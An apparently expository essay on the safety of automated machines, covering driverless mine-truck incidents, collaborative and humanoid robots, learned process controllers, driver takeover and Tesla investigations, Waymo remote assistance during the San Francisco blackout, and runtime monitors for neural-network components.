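On 16 March 2019, an empty truck at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia slid into the path of a loaded one. They were travelling at 14 and 27 km/h, and nobody was hurt. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* quotes the state's director of mine safety as saying that the truck had lost traction as a storm moved through. BHP told him that the storm had come too suddenly for the company to limit the trucks' speed.

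These trucks depend on such limits because they cannot detect a wet road. According to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a report for NIOSH, the trucks rely on traction control and on staff who mark out slow zones. A human driver sees the rain, slows down and warns the others by radio. At 40 km/h, a truck needs about 10 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², a plausible value for dry ground, and about 31 m at 2 m/s², as it might on mud. A truck that plans for dry ground will therefore brake far too late on mud. Rain also wets the whole mine at once, so it can make many trucks fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

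Hard braking, the usual response to danger, can make matters worse on a slippery road. In July 2017, another driverless truck lost grip at 47 km/h on a ramp that had been overwatered to keep the dust down. It slowed to 9 km/h within its lane, then crossed the edge of its programmed path. This triggered full braking, and the truck slid into the bank beside the road. Engineers concluded that it had operated as designed. At Jimblebar, several trucks, which could not tell tumbleweed from a vehicle, slid out of their lanes when they braked for a suddenly detected object.

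Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents with driverless trucks in the Western Australian regulator's records from 2010 to May 2021, ten of which involved lost traction on wet roads. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports that the state's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining contained only a general statement about suspending work in bad weather.

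### Trucks that start again

A month before the Jimblebar collision, on 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed into a parked one. The role of communications in this accident is less certain. Mining.com's *Not so autonomous* reported that the Wi-Fi link to the control centre was believed to have dropped out. A later press account added that the truck had stopped when it lost the link, detected the parked truck when the link returned, and then reversed anyway.

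Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, according to *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* (Burton, 2019). Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree and think some kind of communications error clearly occurred. But they rely on the press account, and the regulator's published summary mentions only the reversing and the contact. A Wi-Fi failure would explain why the truck stopped, but not why it moved again, which caused the collision.

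A near miss in December 2019 is much better documented. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, from the Western Australian regulator WorkSafe WA, describes how a communications trailer failed at an open pit and some vehicles lost their connection. Two driverless trucks nearby were still connected, but they stopped because the system kept a safety zone around each vehicle it could no longer track. Staff believed that the two trucks had lost their connection and sent two operators to drive them away by hand.

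Staff then switched off the nearby vehicles in the system, which removed the zones. In simplified form, the trucks followed this rule:

move = (task unfinished) AND (path clear) AND (nobody has suspended the truck)

The first and third conditions had been true all along, and removing the last zone made the second one true. Although no component on the trucks had failed, both sounded their horns twice and drove forward as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other stepped out of the way.

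Other machines have restarted in similar ways. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that a driverless truck in Queensland reversed into an excavator after communications returned. A machine stopped by a temporary condition is dangerous to approach because it can move as soon as the condition ends. WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable on site. A truck can show that it is in such a state with a light that comes on only when it cannot restart by itself.

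### Are driverless trucks safer overall?

Mining companies say that driverless trucks have far fewer collisions than trucks with drivers, and this is probably true. Rio Tinto reports 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its other sites. The sites may differ in other ways, since most of the driverless ones are in Australia. A collision between two driverless trucks is also unlikely to injure anyone.

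Comparisons of all incidents are less clear. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) studied 998 incidents at one Western Australian mine and found 866 per million hours for driverless trucks, only 11% fewer than the 968 for manned trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite related work by Pascoe in which the overall rate at Jimblebar fell from 590 to 51 over the same years. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the two analyses counted incidents or hours differently.

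The change in the type of incident is easier to establish. Pascoe and colleagues found that the most common hazard involved the driver's awareness in manned trucks and road conditions in driverless ones. A mine that automates its trucks therefore needs better information about its roads.

### Why a fence is easier than a shared floor

Safety in a fenced robot cell depends mostly on whether the gate is closed. A switch on the gate can detect when it opens and cut power to the motors, whatever the controller is doing. Even serious errors in the robot's program then don't endanger anyone outside, as long as the fence can stop a dropped or thrown part.

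On a shared floor, the machine has to detect each person and stop before reaching them. The distance it must keep is roughly

S = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d + m

Here v_p is the person's walking speed and v_r is the robot's speed. The robot takes time t_r to detect the person and react, then time t_s to stop, during which it travels a distance d. The margin m allows for measurement errors.

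Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop, travelling 0.2 m as it brakes. With a safety margin of 0.2 m, it must keep 1.3 m away from the person. If a neural network needs an extra half-second to recognise a person who is bending down, the distance doubles to 2.6 m, which is more than many factory aisles allow.

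The robot also has to detect individual body parts. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examined severe injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator and called for systems that can detect a single hand or other extremity. Such a system has to recognise a gloved hand reaching around a workpiece, which is much harder than detecting an open gate.

Designers can instead make the robot slow and weak enough that a collision does little harm, but the harm also depends on what the robot is holding. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which the German Aerospace Center used a lightweight arm to drive tools such as a screwdriver and a knife into soft tissue. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. A factory may therefore make a safe arm dangerous by changing its gripper.

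People who share a site with driverless machines also need to know where the machines are programmed to go. In August 2014, a driverless truck turned at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground, and collided with a water cart whose driver did not expect it to turn (WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*). A fence separating the two vehicles would have prevented the collision regardless of what the driver expected.

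### Mobile robots, camera-guided grasping and humanoids

Mobile robots caused seven of the 41 deaths that Layne found. Engineers can assess the one workplace where a fixed arm operates, but a mobile robot may encounter a wet floor, a ramp or a glass door. It also carries its own battery, so nobody can make it safe by unplugging it.

Camera-guided grasping makes a fixed arm less predictable. A conventional arm repeats one path, which an engineer can watch in full before production starts. When a neural network chooses where to grip each object, the arm may take a slightly different path every time. A bad choice usually results in a dropped parcel, but it becomes dangerous if the arm can reach a person. Engineers therefore use conventional safety code, rather than the network, to limit the arm's speed and the space it may enter.

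Two-legged humanoid robots also need power to stay upright. If somebody presses the emergency stop and the motors go limp, a 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m hits the floor with about 550 joules of energy, as much as a 10 kg toolbox dropped from 5.6 m. The robot could kneel first, but then the stop depends on the controller that may have caused the emergency. This is a serious objection to using humanoids near people until they can stop safely without the main controller. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, developed around machines that can be stopped safely by cutting their power.

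In July 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid robot hanging from a frame began to thrash its arms and legs while people tried to get clear. Its owner, the robot-fighting company REK, said the team had switched on the whole-body controller while the robot's feet were off the ground. This explanation comes from the owner rather than an investigator, but it is plausible because a controller trained to balance on a floor relies on the floor pushing back. Without that force, each correction fails and the controller may respond with a larger one.

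In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, sued the company over its safety practices. The suit alleged that impact tests had shown Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one robot had malfunctioned and gashed a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations. Too few humanoids are in use so far, and too little data is public, to estimate how often they injure people.

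### Learned control in process plants

A chemical plant or power station has hundreds of conventional control loops, each of which holds a temperature, pressure or flow near a target by moving a valve. A learned controller usually sets the targets for these loops, but in some plants it moves the valves directly.

Engineers limit what the network can do by passing its output through ordinary code. This code might keep a steam valve between 30% and 60% open and let it move by at most two percentage points a minute. If the valve is at 40% and the network outputs 95%, the valve reaches 42% after one minute and stops at 60% after ten, which gives operators time to notice. But limits on single valves cannot prevent every bad combination. More steam and less cooling may each be acceptable alone but overheat a reactor together. Plants therefore also limit temperatures and pressures, and keep an independent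 shutdown system.

Equipment changes as it ages. Suppose a controller has learned how much flow it gains by opening a valve, and the true gain is now k times as large. If the controller repeatedly measures the error and tries to remove all of it, then

error after a correction = (1 − k) × error before it

If a partly clogged valve makes each correction remove only 70% of the error (k = 0.7), 30% remains after one correction and 9% after two, so the plant still reaches its target, but more slowly. If engineers fit a larger valve and k rises to 2.5, each correction overshoots and leaves an error 1.5 times as large in the opposite direction. The flow then swings more and more widely until it reaches a limit. Conventional controllers can fail in the same way, but engineers can calculate their stability margin from the control law. A neural network may respond differently in each state of the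 plant, so engineers have to test it in many states.

A worn valve may also stick and then jump, which can make the flow oscillate even if k is close to 1. If the plant switches to a heavier crude oil, which boils at higher temperatures, the old target may yield the wrong product even though every valve responds normally.

Past operating data seldom cover such changes, because operators keep a plant within a narrow range of conditions. The data can also be misleading. If operators add steam whenever a column cools, high steam flow will often coincide with low temperature in the records, and a carelessly trained model may predict that adding steam cools the column.

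In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind reported that a learned controller was directly operating the cooling plant in Google's data centres. An earlier version had only advised the operators. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the settings with the lowest predicted use that satisfied its safety constraints. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own limits, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

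The energy saving grew from 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months. Google deliberately limited the controller to a narrower range than the plant could handle, which gave up some of the possible saving. These are the company's own results, and they measure energy use, which is weak evidence about rare failures. Cooling also leaves time to correct errors, because a data centre warms up over minutes. A chemical reaction can run away before a controller that acts every five minutes could respond.

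In early 2022, a learned controller from the automation company Yokogawa took on a harder task, running a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. It moved valves that experienced operators had previously adjusted by hand. The plant adopted it permanently in 2023. Yokogawa reported that the controller worked in both summer and winter temperatures and that the same model still worked after a maintenance shutdown. This is encouraging evidence that it can handle ordinary seasonal changes and repairs at one column, but it doesn't show how the controller would handle a new feedstock.

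## Can a human take over when the automation fails?

Engineers often rely on a person to handle situations that a controller cannot. The driver of a Level 2 car has to correct its mistakes within seconds, and a remote assistant has to respond to requests for help from driverless taxis. Both arrangements prevent accidents, but drivers stop paying attention when little goes wrong, and remote assistants can receive more requests than they can answer.

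### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they don't understand well enough to automate. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, which happens rarely and often in unusual circumstances.

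Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over when it fails. A practised plant operator brings a process to its target with a few small adjustments, while a rusty one may overcorrect and set it swinging. Taking over also requires knowing what the process has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time. Even a motivated person struggles to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

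Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training. The copilots of Air France 447, for example, had never practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Car drivers are less prepared than pilots because they get no simulator sessions, and they usually have seconds rather than minutes to take over.

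A simple formula shows how much this can matter:

crash rate = rate of dangerous mistakes by the automation × share that the driver fails to correct

Suppose an early system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its alert driver misses one in 100 of them. The car then crashes once every 10,000 miles. A later version makes such a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and misses half of them, so the car crashes once every 20,000 miles. The automation is 100 times more reliable, but the car is only twice as safe. These numbers are invented, and experiments are needed to measure how far attention actually falls.

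### How quickly and how well do drivers respond?

Most takeover experiments put volunteers in a driving simulator, let the automation drive for a while and then sound an alert. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, did this with 26 drivers in non-urgent situations. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds to resume control, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 140 m in 4.6 seconds and 800 m in 26.

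Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. People respond faster in an emergency. Drivers holding a phone or tablet were slower. Those who had already been through a takeover were faster, which supports Bainbridge's point about practice.

Drivers who take over quickly may still drive badly. When Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five seconds' warning of an obstacle instead of seven, the drivers acted sooner but generally drove worse. The average response time is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

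All these drivers received an alert, but a Level 2 car may not give one if its software fails to detect a hazard such as a stopped lorry. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested this harder case on a track. Seventy-six people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for about half an hour. Then a vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object, although they were looking at it.

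Reminders had kept these drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. The drivers seem to have expected the car to react and realised too late that it would not. A driver in ordinary traffic might be warier than a volunteer on a test track, where nothing seems likely to go badly wrong. But an owner might also trust the car more, after months of seeing it drive well rather than half an hour.

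### What US investigators found in Teslas

In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's older Level 2 system, steered into a crash barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. The NTSB reported in 2020 that the car had detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The agency concluded that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him.

NHTSA analysed 467 crashes in its main Autopilot investigation, which it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to brake for. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak given how freely it let them use Autopilot.

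Crash records overstate how common inattention is, because a driver who brakes in time usually leaves no record, but they do show that inattention can last long enough to cause a fatal crash. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger alerts and checks. NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the update had also crashed.

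On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. The agency is examining whether FSD can act so unexpectedly that a driver has no real chance to supervise it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 initial reports, including 14 of crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and none killed.

Many of the reports involve red lights. In six crashes, a Tesla drove into an intersection against a red light, and at least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. Other reports describe cars entering lanes of oncoming traffic.

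A car that starts moving after a correct stop is awkward to supervise, because the driver has just seen it obey the light. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers

½ × 2 × 2² = 4 m

in the first two seconds. A driver who needs those two seconds to notice and hit the brake will stop the car a little over 5 m from where it started, which may be in the path of crossing traffic.

The evidence about warnings is thin so far. It consists of complaints and first impressions, and NHTSA has not established that the warnings were inadequate. Some owners alleged that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. In some reports, the car appeared to move into an opposing lane with little notice or opportunity for the driver to intervene.

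By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) includes a lack of "accurate, conspicuous, and timely" warnings in the alleged defect. The agency asked Tesla how much time passed between the first alert and each violation, whether the car displayed a demand to take over immediately, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation.

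Those timelines would help to separate drivers who were not watching from those who were watching but had too little time. Better monitoring could help the first group, but the second needs a car that makes fewer sudden mistakes or shows earlier what it is about to do. According to NHTSA (2026), Tesla said in January 2026 that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand. The agency later extended one deadline to 13 April, and no finding appeared to be public by early December.

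### Do monitoring and alerts help?

Alerts change what drivers do. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, 14 people who were new to Autopilot used it for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles, they received 3,858 reminders to pay attention. They typically responded within about three seconds, and after the first week the car escalated to stronger alerts almost two-thirds less often.

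This could mean that drivers became more attentive, or that they learned how little they had to do to silence the reminder. IIHS found some evidence of both. Drivers responded to the reminders promptly, but over time they also looked away and did other things more often around the time of an alert. About half of the reminders came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so the car also measured attention crudely.

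An eye-tracking camera is harder to defeat with a nudge of the wheel, and it can detect a driver looking at a phone. It would probably have helped in many of the Autopilot crashes in which the hazard was visible for five seconds. It would have helped less with the 21 drivers on the test track, who were already looking at the object. Still, most drivers in that experiment avoided the crash without any warning, so human supervision has value, but it is too unreliable to be the only protection against a mistake that a car makes regularly.

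### How remote assistance works

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so companies employ remote assistants. In 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published letters from several companies describing this arrangement.

When a Motional car meets a confusing situation, it stops and sends a remote human assistant information about its surroundings and a proposed plan. The assistant can see through the car's outside cameras and sensors, and can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's requests range from checking whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty to working out how to get around an obstacle.

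The car's software stays in control throughout. It keeps driving or waiting while the request is open, and it can reject the answer. In one of Waymo's examples, a taxi delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a robotaxi directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

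A car's ability to reject advice from a human assistant offers less protection than it may seem to. The software can check a suggested path against its sensors, which can detect a cyclist in the way. But it can't check an answer this way when it requested help because it couldn't establish the fact with confidence. This was the case when an assistant wrongly told a Waymo taxi that a school bus had no active signals.

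*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the senator's office, found that none of seven companies would disclose how often their cars receive human help. Waymo says the raw number means little because its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. That is a poor reason to withhold the data, since Waymo could publish both the total number of requests and the number its software resolves first.

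The report also criticises delays in the connection. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, where about half of its assistants work. The extra tenth of a second would matter to somebody steering a moving car, but for a taxi waiting at a junction it is trivial compared with the time until an assistant is free. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43, which seems to be enough most of the time.

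### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark across a large area. Waymo's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) gave this account of the day to California's public utilities regulator.

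| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its taxis cross them without notable trouble. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down. |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up efforts to park cars or recall them. |
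| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that, under the regulator's definition, a car could not end without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Many cars stopped more than once, and the figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some accounts is a count of stops. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

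The taxis also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. So they could generally recognise a dark signal and follow the rule for it. The requests for confirmation caused the trouble. Waymo says it introduced them out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. First responders had to move at least two of the cars by hand.

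Waymo's phone line for first responders was overloaded as well. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called it 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets.

Waymo says the trouble began around 5 p.m., but the head of the emergency department said that problems with the cars started almost immediately. Records of how long each car stood in traffic could help settle this disagreement, but Waymo declined to disclose them at a city hearing in March 2026. It had at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret.

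### How a backlog grows

Suppose remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute and 100 arrive. Each minute adds 20 to the queue, so after half an hour

(100 − 80) × 30 = 600

requests are waiting. If staff answer them in order of arrival, a new request waits

600 / 80 = 7.5 minutes

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1 min 15 s |
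| 15 | 300 | 3 min 45 s |
| 30 | 600 | 7 min 30 s |

The numbers in this example are invented because Waymo has not published its own. The staff can handle 80% of the demand, yet every car ends up waiting. If arrivals fall to 60 a minute after the surge, clearing the backlog takes another half-hour.

A real queue would differ in some ways. A waiting car may find a gap in the traffic and cancel its request, and it doesn't send a second request while the first is open, so the queue can't grow forever. But Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that can't move until somebody frees the one in front. Smith speculated that poor sorting of requests might have lengthened the delays.

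Sharing a small team among thousands of cars makes sense as long as the cars need help for unrelated reasons. If they send 60 requests a minute on average, chance alone would produce a minute with 100 requests less than once a year, and half an hour of such minutes practically never. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at the same time for the same reason. This is a common-cause failure, like ice in all three speed probes of an airliner, but here it overwhelms the human backup. Months of quick answers on normal days are therefore very little evidence of how a remote team will cope with a city-wide emergency.

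### Was it a software failure or a management failure?

Fortune reports that Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo's handling of the school bus incidents, blamed the robotaxis' problems during the blackout on an "operational management failure" rather than on their software. He thought Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble. He warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of them blocking the roads.

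The timeline largely supports him. Even by Waymo's account, the company took 55 minutes to suspend service after requests surged, and it had known about dark signals for five hours before that. Waymo told the city it had not paused at once because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. That aim is reasonable, but the company could have stopped accepting new trips while finishing existing ones.

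Software and management are harder to separate than Koopman's phrase implies, because either the engineers or the managers could have prevented the backlog. The engineers had programmed the cars to wait for an answer, and the managers had let the fleet grow without making sure enough people could give one.

Waymo has since changed both. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. An internal alert warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example above, cutting arrivals from 100 a minute to 75 would prevent the queue, while an alert after five minutes would warn staff when the queue had reached 100 requests instead of 600. Waymo also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), it would not say how many extra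 staff there were.

When the cars send fewer questions, they cross more dark junctions without a human check. Given 7,000 successful crossings, this is probably a good trade-off, although Waymo has not disclosed how many of those crossings a remote assistant confirmed. The marker for blackouts also does not help in other kinds of emergency. If an earthquake brought down the mobile network, the cars could not send requests, and extra assistants would be no use.

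In Austin in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and a police officer had to get into the car and drive it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Stalled Waymos also contributed to gridlock in San Francisco during the Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked California for statewide standards on how driverless cars must operate during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

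## Can a controller detect that it cannot cope and reach a safe state?

If no human can take over in time, the controller has to detect the problem and bring the machine to a safe state by itself. Engineers often add a runtime monitor, a separate check on the running controller that can warn, restrict or override it. Monitors can be very dependable when the danger shows up in a measured quantity such as speed or pressure. Judging whether a neural network has interpreted a camera image correctly is much harder. In tests from 2025 and 2026, monitors for learned components often missed errors, raised many false alarms, or did both.

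### Ways to detect unfamiliar input

The simplest method uses the network's own confidence score. The monitor rejects an answer if the highest probability falls below a threshold, such as 70%. But in fog the network can still give a wrong answer a high score, and an object it misses gets no score.

Another method compares several networks trained from different random starting weights. If five networks predict that a cyclist will move 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 m in the next second, they roughly agree. Predictions of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 11 m suggest that none of them is reliable. A variant that needs less computing runs one network several times with randomly chosen parts switched off. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports a test of this variant on 113,000 episodes of simulated driving. Cars crashed, left the road or failed to finish in 1% of the least uncertain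 tenth of episodes and 15% of the most uncertain tenth. Disagreement is therefore a useful signal, but even the most uncertain episodes usually ended well. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the uncertainty had no visible cause in 17 of the 100 most uncertain moments. Networks trained on the same images can also make the same wrong prediction, which this method cannot detect.

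A monitor can also measure how far an input lies from the training data. Inside a network, each image becomes a list of numbers, h(x), that describes its content. The monitor calculates the distance to the nearest training example,

distance = min over i of ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖

and raises an alarm if this is too large. It fails when the network's inner description of a strange object happens to resemble that of a familiar one.

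Measuring reconstruction error requires a second network, which compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. After training on ordinary road scenes, this network should rebuild similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The method can easily miss a small object, because one that fills 40 × 40 pixels of a one-megapixel image affects only 0.16% of the pixels and barely changes the total error.

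Checks between sensors, such as comparing the radar's output with the camera software's, need no training data, but they fail when both are wrong in the same way. A car can also compare its earlier predictions with what the surrounding traffic then did, but it has to wait for the traffic to move.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A controller can respond correctly to an unfamiliar input and wrongly to a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training images. The network may also fail to learn a sign that was in its data because of how the engineers set up the training. A monitor that looks for novelty is unlikely to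 catch this last error. *EqC* (2026) reports that robots, too, often fail in familiar set-ups because an object slips or is hidden from view, and can succeed in unfamiliar ones.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could predict when an object detector would miss a person in 2,693 ordinary photographs. One score was the probability that a monitor rates a photograph with a missed person as more suspicious than one without, so guessing scores 50%. Three standard novelty detectors scored between 52% and 54%. The photographs resembled the training data, so there was almost no novelty to detect.

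Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's failures, and it scored 93%. At a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, the share of people the detector missed in photographs the monitor accepted fell from 36% to 16%. In images of rain, snow and fog, it fell only from 34% to 29%. Such a monitor is itself a learned component, and seems to lose much of its value in conditions that differ from its training data.

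Combining different monitors helps, but their false alarms add up. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used three monitors on a network that locates the runway for a landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft was on an approved approach path, another compared image properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and the third checked for unusual values inside the network. The network made errors on 20% of 2,212 test images.

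Together, the monitors rejected 48% of the images the network got wrong, but also 39% of those it got right. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 41% of the errors. The network still made errors on 18% of the images that passed all three monitors. This comparison somewhat understates the path monitor's performance, because that monitor is meant to reject every image from outside the approved path, whether or not the network can find the runway. Still, Dario and colleagues concluded that such monitors reject too much to be usable in safety-critical systems yet.

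They also added artificial weather and sensor faults. In the heaviest fog, the monitor of image properties rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71% of them. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor caught only 16% of the network's errors, presumably because the blurred images kept a normal brightness and level of detail.

Robot tests show the choice of threshold more clearly. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor tested on five tasks, two of them on real robots: folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The monitor used two warning signs: a series of camera images unlike those from earlier successful runs, and a wide scatter among the movements that the network proposed for the same situation.

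| Rule for raising an alarm | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs, strict thresholds | 72% | 16% |
| Both signs, loose thresholds | 91% | 35% |
| Either sign, loose thresholds | 100% | 95% |

The strict thresholds also gave later warnings, and even an accurate warning is of little use after the robot has dropped an object. On average, the warnings came 47% of the way through the time allowed for a task, compared with 30% for the loose thresholds.

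Some monitors for cars search the road for objects that belong to no known category. *LARAD* (2026) describes one that can detect 95% of the pixels of such objects while wrongly flagging 2.5% of the others. In an image with 300,000 pixels of ordinary road, that would be 7,500 wrongly flagged pixels. Software can discard isolated specks, but this may also discard small, distant obstacles, which the monitor already detects less well. The standard tests also ignore everything outside the road region, as *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out, so false alarms from trees and buildings don't count.

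### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one moment in 100,000 is dangerous. A monitor catches 99% of the dangerous moments and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the ordinary ones. In ten million moments, there are 100 dangerous ones, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 ordinary moments. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

Detecting every dangerous moment would add only one real alarm, so it would hardly change this result. Reducing false alarms would change it far more. The next table treats each moment as one second.

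| Ordinary moments flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 17 minutes |
| 0.01% | 9% | 2.8 hours |
| 0.001% | 50% | 28 hours |

The robot monitor flagged 35% of successful runs, but a run lasts much longer than a second, so this figure is not directly comparable with a per-second rate. Still, a car that made an emergency stop every 17 minutes would be unusable, and probably dangerous.

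One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. This helps less when false alarms come in clusters, as they often do, because a shadow that triggers one in one image is still there in the next. If false alarms were independent and had a rate of 0.1%, three in a row would occur only once in a billion moments. A car at 70 mph also travels about 31 m during each second of waiting. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between the delay before an alarm and the average time between false ones.

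Another remedy is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. If 1% of alarms are real, slowing down slightly at each one may be worthwhile, but braking hard on a motorway probably isn't. The car can slow down first and stop only if the evidence grows. This works better for a driverless car than for a Level 2 system such as Tesla's, where degradation detection depends on a human acting on its warnings and loses its value if drivers learn to ignore them.

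### How a simple controller can take over from a complex one

A monitor can sometimes check whether a simpler controller could still bring the machine to safety, instead of determining whether a neural network is right. This design, called the Simplex architecture, has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly, and a monitor that switches between them.

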